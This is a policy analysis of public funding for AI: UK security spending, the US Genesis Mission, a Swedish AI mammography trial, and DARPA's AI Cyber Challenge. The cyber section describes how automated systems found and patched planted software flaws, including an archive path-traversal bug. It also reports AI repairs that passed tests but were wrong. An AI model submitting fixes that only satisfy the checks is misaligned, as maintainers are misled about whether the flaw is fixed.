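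The best-known test of this tool concerned pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis and kills many young children in poor countries. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines against it. Manufacturers who joined agreed to sell to poor countries for no more than $3.50 a dose over ten years, and the fund paid an extra $3.50 on the early doses. In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder counted three vaccines and more than 150 million immunised children, and estimated that about 700,000 lives had been saved. Kremer had helped to develop the idea of such commitments, so he was not a neutral judge. More importantly, rich countries already had a pneumococcal vaccine in 2007, and improved versions were in late trials. The scheme is therefore decent evidence that a purchase promise persuades companies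 to build factories and serve poor customers, but it offers little evidence on whether a promise can lead to an invention that is still far off.

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, combined several funding tools. The government gave Moderna, a company with no approved product, about $955 million for development, and later ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech declined development money from the programme but accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, which the government would pay for only after regulators authorised the vaccine and the companies delivered it. American regulators authorised both vaccines for emergency use in December 2020. The government also agreed to pay up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca and up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK, but American regulators authorised neither vaccine.

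IFP credits the programme with producing a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. It also calls this the first fully approved mRNA vaccine, which was Pfizer and BioNTech's. The programme helped that vaccine mainly by guaranteeing a sale and speeding up regulation. It is hard to say how much sooner the vaccine arrived as a result, since every government wanted one. The contracts are more instructive. They differed because a large company could bear the cost of failure itself, while a small one needed the state to bear it. Nobody knew which vaccine would work, so the government backed several and accepted that some of the money would go to failures. A country preparing for a pandemic that hasn't started would have to do all this without the public pressure of 2020.

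### Buying, investing and lending machines

In procurement, the government buys something for its own use. Under an ordinary contract, the supplier bears the risk of failure because the buyer can refuse to pay. Procurement suits technology that nearly works and that the state needs. Small companies often can't compete for these contracts because they lack the turnover, cash or track record that public bodies demand. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes a scheme meant to change this by paying some suppliers upfront, which moves part of the risk to the taxpayer. The scheme's first four competitions cover hospital productivity, efficient computing, AI for military systems, and tests of how secure AI agents are.

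Winners of the competitions keep the intellectual property. That helps them grow and sell abroad, but it also means the public may pay to develop a security test that a school then has to buy. Where the aim is a public good, a government could pay more and require the company to publish the tool.

An equity stake makes the state a part-owner, so it shares the company's losses and profits with private investors. This suits a company that could earn good money but can't raise enough capital. It doesn't help with a free software fix, which will never earn anything. It also gives the state a financial interest in companies that it may have to regulate. The UK's Sovereign AI fund, which has up to £500 million, makes equity investments along with other kinds of support. In June 2026 the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said that it had made three equity investments and that six companies had received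 computing time (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*). Between 16 April and 5 June 2026 the fund also offered grants of $1.3 million to $12 million for valuable datasets and automated laboratories, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026).

Computing time and model credits (free use of a company's AI models) suit people who have a good idea and the skills to pursue it but can't afford the machines. If the project fails, the provider loses the value of the computing and the recipients lose their time. Demand is high. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months for over 67 million hours on AI processors, equivalent to about 7,600 processors running nonstop for a year. People ask for more of anything that is free, so this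 isn't a reliable measure of need. But a fund with too many good applicants could measure additionality by drawing lots among applications of similar quality and comparing how the winners and losers are doing two years later.

A regulatory sandbox costs the least. A regulator lets companies try a product under supervision, with some rules relaxed or clarified, and uses the results to learn how to regulate it. This helps when a product is ready but nobody knows whether it is legal, such as an AI agent that repairs a water company's computers without asking first. The company testing the product pays for the trial. The water company's customers also bear some risk, so the regulator needs to decide beforehand who compensates them if the agent breaks something.

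### Britain's package as a portfolio

HM Treasury's plan of 24 October 2026 uses most of these tools. The table combines its figures with those in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The government did not sort the items by tool, so the last column is an interpretation based on its descriptions.

| Item | Money | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Public research institution, plus model credits from companies |
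| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65m | Not specified |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Research and testing inside government |
| Vulnerability centre | £70m | Public service |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Includes a £25m challenge fund for companies; a sandbox may follow |
| **Security programmes** | **£415m** | |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | Equity stakes |
| Research and procurement scheme | £60m | Procurement |
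| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Support for local projects |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m over three years | Publicly funded research |
| Chip design academy | £18m | Training |
| AI challenge prize | £15m | Prize |
| **Other listed items** | **£206m** | |

The listed items add up to £621 million, though the government didn't present that total. Four days later, the Budget took the package above £700 million (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). The additions included £40 million for a unit that will detect and respond to AI systems acting outside their intended controls. Another £24 million will go to cyber security in hospitals, schools and other public services. These two items bring security spending to £479 million.

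About 70% of the original £415 million goes to the lab, the AI Security Institute and the vulnerability centre. Taxpayers bear nearly all the risk if these bodies fail. That is reasonable for testing models and looking for weaknesses, because the findings help many organisations at once and no single customer would pay for them. But a public body has no competitors and doesn't go bankrupt if its work is poor, so the government would need to judge it by other measures, such as how many of the weaknesses it finds are fixed within a month and how many the owners already knew about.

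The case that public money funds work that would not otherwise happen is stronger for the AI Security Institute than for the Sovereign AI Fund. Developers test their own models, but a company has mixed motives when it decides which results to publish, and its competitors are unlikely to let it inspect their unreleased models. Private investors, by contrast, already compete to fund promising AI companies. Ministers also justify the fund as a way to make Britain less dependent on foreign technology. It could do that even if private investors would have supplied the same money, provided the companies stay in Britain.

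The biosecurity lab will depend heavily on the AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic may each contribute up to £100 million, so together they could provide twice as much as the state. EconoTimes notes that these contributions consist of computing, model access and technical support, not cash. The lab gets strong models cheaply, but it may build its methods around two suppliers' products, which it would then find awkward to criticise or replace.

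None of the listed security items is an advance market commitment. The government has not said how it will spend the £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures. That sum would cover less than a third of the £200 million development in the earlier calculation, and the £1 billion promise would exceed the entire package. Britain has set aside large sums to buy new technology in a more commercial field. Under the *UK AI Hardware Plan*, published in June 2026, the government will spend £150 million on next-generation chips for running AI models and £250 million on more specialised ones, according to ITPro's *UK’s AI Hardware Plan welcomed by industry*. If those chips work, they will have other customers, but a drug against an engineered virus might never have any.

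Ministers also plan to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to tackle insecure technology at its source. The resulting rules could do more to correct externalities than some of the spending. If the shared software in the first example were a commercial product, a law making its vendor pay for the £500,000 of yearly losses would give the vendor a strong reason to spend £100,000 on the fix, and the state would pay only for enforcement. But the software is free, and its maintainers may be a few volunteers who could never pay such damages, so somebody else would still have to pay for the fix.

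## Can public missions speed up AI for science and public services?

A government can also combine several funding tools around one stated goal and get agencies, companies and universities to work towards it together. Policy researchers call such a programme a public mission. Operation Warp Speed was one, and its goal was easy to check by whether regulators authorised a vaccine. The main American mission for AI in science is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Its goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within ten years is much harder to check.

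The Department of Energy (DOE) leads the mission, and Darío Gil, its under secretary for science, directs it. The department looks after the country's nuclear weapons and has 17 national laboratories, with supercomputers, particle accelerators and decades of experimental data. Its Office of Science is the largest American funder of the physical sciences, according to Cho in the journal *Science*.

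### From the order to the first projects

The centrepiece is a computing platform. Zhang (2025) reports in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, written for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), that the order calls for the platform to draw on federal scientific datasets. Scientists would use it to train foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a plan to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets.

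Suppose a chemist wants a molecule that separates one rare-earth metal from crushed ore. A model trained on earlier measurements could propose ten thousand candidates. A supercomputer could simulate how strongly each one binds the metal, and a robotic laboratory could make and test the best fifty. The results, including the failures, would be added to the training data for the next round. Few university chemists have access to all of this equipment, and the platform is meant to provide it in one place.

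The order set deadlines but provided no money. FedScoop reported that it required a plan to protect the datasets from cyberattacks, followed by a demonstration of the platform by the middle of 2026. In December 2025 DOE announced its first awards, worth $320 million and mostly for its own laboratories. They included $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will host data and models for other researchers, and $30 million for a consortium at Argonne National Laboratory that aims to build self-improving AI models for science. The Argonne project is closer to general acceleration than the others, since methods that let a chemistry model improve itself may work for other models too. Zhang noted that some of the $320 million was for programmes that DOE had opened to applicants in 2024, before the mission existed.

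DOE then set out what the platform was for in a list of 26 challenges, published on 12 February 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). The challenges include faster delivery of fusion energy, cheaper nuclear clean-up, better forecasts of water supply and a modern electricity grid. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* notes that the list also covers better nuclear weapons and improved mapping of underground oil and gas. The mission therefore serves the administration's priorities, some of which not everyone would consider beneficial.

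IFP supports the mission but thinks 26 challenges are too many. The executive order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal. Most of the challenges grew out of work already under way at the national laboratories, so dropping one could cost a laboratory money and annoy the senators from its state, which may explain why the list is so long. Some of the goals are nevertheless specific. One is to deliver nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Gil also promised error-resistant quantum computers by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade.

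DOE then invited outside teams to compete for $293 million in two phases. Phase I awards pay $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, according to *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, a blog post by Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications. Phase II awards pay $6 million to $15 million over three years and require a partnership between national laboratories, industry, and universities or other nonprofits. Teams could apply directly for Phase II, or start with Phase I and apply for Phase II later.

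Paying in stages should let DOE drop weaker ideas cheaply, but the timetable makes this harder. Phase I winners must apply for Phase II by 17 December 2026, according to the call as reproduced in NJIT's *The Genesis Mission*. DOE selected most of them on 22 July, less than five months before that deadline, and their projects last nine months. Reviewers will therefore have to judge many of these teams on early evidence.

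The July selection covered 278 projects out of more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). The largest project, Prometheus, gets $60 million over three years to use AI in designing, licensing, building and running nuclear reactors. That is about a fifth of the July funding, so the other 277 projects receive less than $1 million each on average. Most of them are short trials of an idea. According to the announcement, selection did not yet commit DOE to pay, because DOE still had to negotiate each award and could withdraw.

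On 8 October the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million, about $13 million each, and six Phase I projects. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a total of 297 projects for the first year, although the July and October selections add up to 296. It also calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, where the department still wrote "AI" in July. The new label isn't evidence that the projects use more capable systems.

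### What the $5 billion includes

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced in July that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. The 278 projects are sharing roughly $300 million, not $5 billion. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* explains that agencies are contributing datasets and facilities as well as awards and other funding. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) lists the main sums that officials announced at a summit the same day.

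| Contributor | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DOE | Over $250m | Research awards from its own budget |
| Department of Defense | Over $200m for fiscal year 2026 | "On track" to commit |
| Department of Defense | Over $1.3bn for fiscal year 2027 | "On track" to commit |
| NASA | Over $100m | Estimate for the next few years |
| Companies and other partners | Over $800m | May include contributions in kind |

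The federal sums in the table total about $1.85 billion, most of it military funding for a year whose budget Congress had not yet passed. Neither outlet breaks down the remaining $3 billion or so. Some of it may be the estimated value of things the agencies already owned. Sharing an existing dataset can be very useful to science, but it doesn't increase government spending.

The partners' $800 million is separate from the $5 billion of federal commitments. Google's share of the $800 million is $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, which are units of model use. The credits may cost Google much less to provide than their list price.

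### Results so far

The mission has produced many awards but few results that an outsider could check. In December 2025 Gil told Congress that DOE had already built some workflows in which supercomputers run experiments on their own and adjust them in response to the results. In October he said that the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible". He gave no measurements to support either statement. The October announcement describes what the projects plan to do. A team at the University of California San Diego plans to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to build a computer simulation of its demonstration fusion device.

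It is too early to expect much more. Nine-month projects chosen in July 2026 would finish in April 2027 at the earliest. Some goals will be easy to check, since anyone can count the structures in a database. Others will take years to check, because nobody can confirm that AI halved the cost of running a reactor until the reactor is operating.

Gil also told Congress that AI models were 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. Such figures can be true of a single step and still have a modest effect on a whole project. If a step takes up a share *p* of a project's time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

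1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose simulation takes 30% of the time and AI makes it 1,000 times faster. The project then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.7 + 0.0003), or about 1.43. To double the speed, AI has to remove half of all the time spent, and that includes time spent building equipment, waiting for permits and applying for grants. Kratsios makes a similar point in a July report to the president. Kratsios (2026), in *Science*, writes that old institutions will slow down even the most capable models.

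DOE's proposed measures of success, which Gil named in December 2025, are computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' problem-solving ability, and whether scientists adopt them. All four could improve without any additional discoveries, so they would not show whether productivity had doubled. Because DOE turned down more than 4,700 applications, it could run a better test by comparing the teams that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it, and counting what each group had published, patented or built after several years. The two groups should be similar in quality, so a large difference in output would probably be due to the money.

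The best evidence that this kind of programme can work comes from AlphaFold, an AI model for predicting protein structures that was built before the mission began. In 1971 Brookhaven National Laboratory, now one of DOE's laboratories, began collecting the three-dimensional structures of proteins in what became the Protein Data Bank. Scientists around the world added structures for decades, most of them at public expense. Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, then trained AlphaFold on the data. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that the organisers had not yet published, AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and two of its developers later shared a Nobel Prize. But this took almost fifty years, and the people who started the collection could not have planned for AlphaFold.

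### Is the mission taking money from other research?

Many scientists fear that DOE is paying for Genesis by cutting its other programmes. Cho reported in late 2025 that plans for separate AI and fusion offices had raised fears that the Office of Science would be left with whatever nobody else wanted. Granted AI wrote in a post that Genesis displaces ordinary grants because both draw on the same budget. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 20 November 2026).

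The published figures suggest that some money has moved and that the administration wants to move more. IFP found that most of the mission's early funding came from DOE's regular budget, including money for work that the Office of Science was already supporting. Congress had added $150 million in new money for civilian AI science and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency in a 2025 law. Where DOE has only put the Genesis name on an existing AI project, other fields lose nothing, but science gains little. Starting new AI work within a fixed budget means cutting other work.

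Funding for other science could shrink under the administration's request for fiscal year 2027. The request would increase the total for all the offices under Gil by only $116 million, to $8.38 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The request also includes $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis. If that office counts towards Gil's total, more than $1 billion would have to come from cuts or transfers elsewhere. AIP reports proposed cuts of 20% to basic energy sciences and 9% each to particle physics and nuclear physics, mostly in research.

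A 9% budget cut can be severe for researchers who depend on grants, because a physics programme can't easily scale down facilities such as accelerators. Rameika (2026), in *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)*, puts the 2026 nuclear physics budget at $866 million, of which 23%, or about $199 million, pays for research. The rest pays for running and building facilities. If a 9% cut to the whole budget, or $78 million, came entirely out of research, research funding would fall by about 39%.

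Some of the money would return to the same fields. Rameika, who heads DOE's particle and nuclear physics programmes, lists Genesis work in both, and one of the October awards supports calculations in fundamental particle physics at MIT. The money may help physicists who want to train models without helping those who need a new detector. The request is also only a proposal. A House committee approved $8.525 billion for the Office of Science, an increase of $125 million, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. IFP reported that the House did not plan to include the extra money for the AI office.

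The dispute also reaches beyond DOE. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* cites Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, who said that Genesis should be one part of the federal research portfolio and not a substitute for other agencies' work. The administration had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 55%. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for DOE research, asked Congress in its *ESC FY 2026 Office of Science Conference Statement* (2025) to meet the Office of Science's core needs before adding up to $5 billion for AI, quantum technology, fusion and microelectronics. That order would protect core research, but it requires money that Congress has not provided. DOE could settle much of the argument by publishing, for each field, how much it awarded to projects without AI before and after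 the mission began.

### Britain, the EU and China

Britain's science ministry published a much smaller AI for Science Strategy in November 2025, with up to £137 million in funding. It concentrates on five fields, including medical research and materials. Its first mission aims for AI to help researchers get new drugs ready for clinical trials within 100 days by 2030. This is a better target than doubling productivity because it is specific enough that failure would be clear. But most drugs that enter trials never reach patients, so getting drugs to trials faster could just mean more failed trials unless AI also improves the choice of drugs.

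The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy, from October 2025, mainly aims to get organisations to use existing AI. It directs about €1 billion from existing EU programmes to health care, manufacturing, energy, public administration and other sectors. The Commission wants organisations to adopt an "AI first" policy, which means considering AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions. The strategy also includes a network of AI-equipped medical screening centres. These could improve diagnosis in places that are short of specialists, if the software works as well there as in the hospitals that tested it.

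China has set the most ambitious targets for adoption. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" initiative, with science first among six areas. They call for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. With such targets, Beijing tells local officials and state-owned companies that it expects quick results. But the guidelines don't specify how to calculate the rate, and an official under pressure can meet a target for use without improving anything. For example, a hospital that installs an AI assistant on every computer would look like a success even if its doctors ignored it.

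### A measured case: breast screening in Sweden

Public services can test AI much more rigorously than this. Sweden offers regular mammograms to women aged 40 to 74, and two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in southern Sweden to this standard method or to one that used AI. In the AI group, commercial software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided whom to call back.

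Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the main screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than those using the standard method (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0) and needed 44% fewer readings. The false-alarm rate was almost the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without it. Because the trial assigned women to each method at random, differences in age or health are unlikely to explain the result.

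Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers diagnosed in the two years after a clear screening, which include many that screening missed. In 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the result was good evidence that halving the reading for many scans had not made screening less safe. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer. It also tested only one product in one well-organised screening programme, so another country would need to check the software on its own patients and machines.

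Evidence on office work is weaker. In 2025 the British government reported that 20,000 civil servants had saved an average of 26 minutes a day with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, by their own estimates. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. People may misjudge how much time they save, or spend it on things that don't matter to the public. Breast screening is easier to evaluate because each image leads to a decision, and doctors later learn whether many of those decisions were right.

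### What a mission adds when companies already lead

American companies spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and universities combined, according to Kratsios. They also lead in much of what Genesis is trying to build. According to IFP, industry has produced most of the leading AI models for science, start-ups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have raised large sums for robotic laboratories, and companies spend far more on data centres than DOE can afford. A public mission would therefore add little by building a slightly worse version of a commercial product.

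IFP therefore advises DOE to focus on basic science, classified research and problems that need national coordination, such as the electricity grid. A utility can use AI to run its own power lines, but it has little reason to share data that would mainly help its neighbours prevent a blackout. The case for DOE producing data is also strong, because it owns accelerators and x-ray sources that no company would build, and thousands of laboratories can use the measurements. The larger RNA database suits DOE well, as do models for cleaning up old nuclear sites, where the government is the main customer.

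The case for public money is weaker where private investors are already interested. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which leads one of the October projects, had raised nearly $3 billion by 2025 and already has a strong reason to simulate its own device. Prometheus has attracted more than $200 million from industry partners and $30 million in private capital, nearly four times its federal award. Public money may have drawn in private money, or the companies might have done much of the work anyway; the totals alone are consistent with either. The public benefit may depend on what the companies are required to share, such as safety data that regulators and rival reactor designers could use.

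The terms of the mission's AI partnerships matter too. OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA are among at least 24 organisations that have signed agreements with DOE. Members contribute computing power, AI tokens or expertise, and in return benefit from DOE's data, facilities and scientists. IFP warns that the government could end up simply handing these resources to industry. It suggests that a new government AI model would be worth building if, for example, anyone could download and modify it. In August 2026 DOE opened applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative.

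Companies also tend to neglect large trials of their AI products. In the Swedish trial, a private company made the software, but a public screening programme randomised 106,000 women and followed them for two years. A vendor has less reason to pay for such a trial, because a bad result might reduce its sales and a good one might benefit competitors with similar products. Health services, schools and tax offices already handle enough cases to run trials of this size, often for little more than the cost of keeping good records.

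## What did a public competition for AI cyber defence achieve?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build AI systems that find and repair security flaws in real open-source software without human help. Much critical infrastructure depends on such software, but few users pay for its upkeep. Judges could check in about a week whether a system had met the challenge's goal, whereas it will take years to tell whether the Genesis Mission has made research more productive.

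DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, in which automated systems attacked and defended simplified programs in a controlled testbed. The AI Cyber Challenge used real software, gave teams access to large language models, and no longer had them attack each other. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of the contest, describes a move from laboratory demonstrations to tools that people can deploy. ARPA-H, a federal agency for health research, joined DARPA in 2024, and Google (2024) helped to design the challenges.

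Forty-two teams entered. At the semifinal in August 2024, their systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15 of them, according to DARPA (2024), and seven teams went on to the final. DARPA paid each finalist $2 million before the final, or $14 million in total, which helped universities and small companies to compete. It then awarded the top three teams $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, or $8.5 million in total, for their performance in the final.

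### A week without human help

In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours, and the teams could not intervene. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the contest, reports that each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. Some of these researchers belonged to the winning team and others helped run the contest. They had the full competition database, but also an interest in the contest looking worthwhile.

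The organisers planted flaws by hand in real projects such as Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. They modelled most of the flaws on past ones but wrote them afresh, so that a language model couldn't just repeat a fix from its training data.

One planted flaw was in Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could use links between files to place its contents outside the intended folder. To prove the flaw was real, a system had to produce an archive that triggered it. The system then had to change the code to stop such attacks while still letting ordinary archives unpack.

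Most systems searched for flaws with both fuzzers and language models. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. A language model can instead read the code, work out where it might fail, and write an input for that spot. Most teams let the two methods share results, so that a model's input that nearly triggered a flaw could become a starting point for the fuzzer. The systems also had to judge alerts from other security tools, and link each flaw to its repair in a single report.

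### Why repairs earned the most points

A repair was worth up to 6 points, a proof that a flaw existed up to 2, and a correct judgement on an alert up to 1. The points shrank with time:

points = weight × (0.5 + time left / (2 × time allowed)).

The Commons Compress task lasted six hours, so a repair after 45 minutes earned 6 × (0.5 + 5.25/12), or about 5.6 points. A team that correctly linked a proof to a repair also got a bonus of half the combined points for the proof and repair, while a wrong link turned the bonus into a penalty. Ignoring delays, a team earned 2 points for only finding a flaw and 12 points (2 + 6 + 4) for finding it, repairing it and linking the proof to the repair.

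These weights matter because attackers can also use tools that find flaws, but they have no use for repairs. If DARPA had paid only for finding flaws, it would have funded tools that help attackers about as much as defenders. Its rules gave teams a reason to put most of their effort into repairs. Some of the risk remained because the systems still had to find flaws, and DARPA required teams to publish their systems to receive the prizes.

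The weights also strongly affected the ranking. One team, 42-b3yond-6ug, earned the second-highest score for proofs but finished sixth because of a bug in its software for submitting repairs.

DARPA discouraged guessing too. It multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy a team lost almost nothing, and at 40% it lost 13%. This left room for experiments but penalised teams that submitted many bad reports, which in real life burden the open-source maintainers who have to read them. Theori, a security company, was ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

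### Flaws found and repaired

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). Axios and others reported rates of 77% and 61%, which were based on DARPA's initial count of 70 planted flaws, before the organisers corrected the total. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, which would be 43 out of 54, or about 80%.

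The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 repairs, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 and 12. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit, then arranged for engineers to check every candidate before anyone told the maintainers. Woeste reports for the fund in *Hack to the Future* that the engineers reproduced all 27 candidates, but some were not security problems. The Apache POI project, for example, warns users to expect any kind of exception when it processes a document, so an input that causes one doesn't count as a flaw. Other projects had fixed their flaws before the engineers checked them.

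Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost per success, which can be a proof, a repair, a judgement on an alert or a linked report, so it is not the price of a repaired flaw. The presentation also gives total spending of $359,000, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of flaws. The winner's costs give a better idea of the price of a repair. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 and earned 171 points for repairs worth at most 6 points each, so it made at least 29 repairs at no more than about $3,600 each, including the search. That is cheap for security work, although it leaves out two years of development.

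### Reliability decided the ranking

The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues. The final scores also include points for alerts and linked reports, minus penalties.

| Team | Final score | Proofs | Repairs | Computing and model costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | $31,800 |
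| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta appears to have had by far the best technology, but much of its lead came from keeping its system running. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third of the final's seven phases, and Theori's after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Some systems ran out of disk space when they tried to build Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. Low scores may therefore reflect a crash more than a weak method. Money was rarely the problem, since five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their model credits.

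To find out how hard the flaws were to find and repair, Zhang and colleagues ran basic tools on them under ideal conditions. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, a general coding agent, repaired 33 when given an input that triggered each flaw. They conclude that a system applying such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

Language models helped the contest systems find 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, mostly in tasks where the systems could see which code had recently changed. One was the Commons Compress flaw, which the fuzzer missed because random changes to an archive are very unlikely to produce the right arrangement of links. The systems also made 16 repairs that the basic repair tools couldn't.

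The most serious weakness was that some repairs passed every automatic test but were still wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand and found that 38% of Claude Code's passing repairs were wrong. One repair to Commons Compress rewrote the links inside archives, when it should only have rejected those that led outside the folder. Another common mistake was stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting its cause. The two leading contest systems did better, getting about 84% and 79% of their repairs right, but a maintainer would still have to read every repair.

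### From released code to working tools

All seven teams published their systems, as the rules required. But when Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the code more than six months later for *OSS-CRS*, they found that the systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had shut down after the final. Each team had also built its own version of the same supporting software, and it was hard to combine one team's search tool with another's repair tool. Some teams had released simpler versions, including one from Trail of Bits (2025) that runs on a laptop.

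Chin and colleagues of Team Atlanta built a common platform for such systems. It runs on a single machine, and after moving their own system to it, they found ten unknown flaws in eight projects. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took over the platform in April 2026. Diecks (2026) explains in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the foundation also wants people to check reports and repairs before maintainers receive them.

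Maintainers already receive more AI-written reports of software flaws than they can handle. According to Chin and colleagues, the curl project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after unconfirmed AI submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Maintainers of the video software FFmpeg criticised Google for sending valid reports without fixes. The contest's emphasis on proving and fixing flaws suits this problem well, but a wrong fix that passes the tests also takes up a maintainer's time.

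DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of the scheme in March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite. The agencies paid out $830,000 of the $1.4 million, an average of $10,000 per flaw.

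Some teams have continued the work. By Woeste's count, Fuzzing Brain has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers have fixed 36 of them. Team Atlanta has found 25 in 16 projects, and nine have been fixed. The number of fixes is a better measure than the contest score because maintainers decided that those flaws were worth fixing.

Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt these systems. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five such organisations. Some didn't understand how the system would work with their equipment, some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, where its partnership with the US health department has fixed many flaws. But the devices' software is usually available only as machine code, which is hard for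 language models to read, so the company had to build an entirely new system.

### General-purpose models caught up

In February 2026, members of Team Atlanta tested ten combinations of general coding agents and models on the 63 planted flaws from the 2025 contest. Their *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combinations correctly repaired about 45, compared with 33 for the agent from 2025 and 43 for all the contest systems together. The comparison with the contest systems favours the newer agents, which received an input that triggered each flaw, while the contest systems had to find their own. Between 20% and 40% of the repairs that passed the automatic tests were still wrong.

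By September general agents were ahead in a fairer comparison. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the top three contest systems on mid-2026 models and compared them with general agents on 213 repair tasks. The researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code, because about a quarter of the agents' repairs on an earlier test had closely resembled the developers' own. They also chose flaws whose cause was away from where the program crashed.

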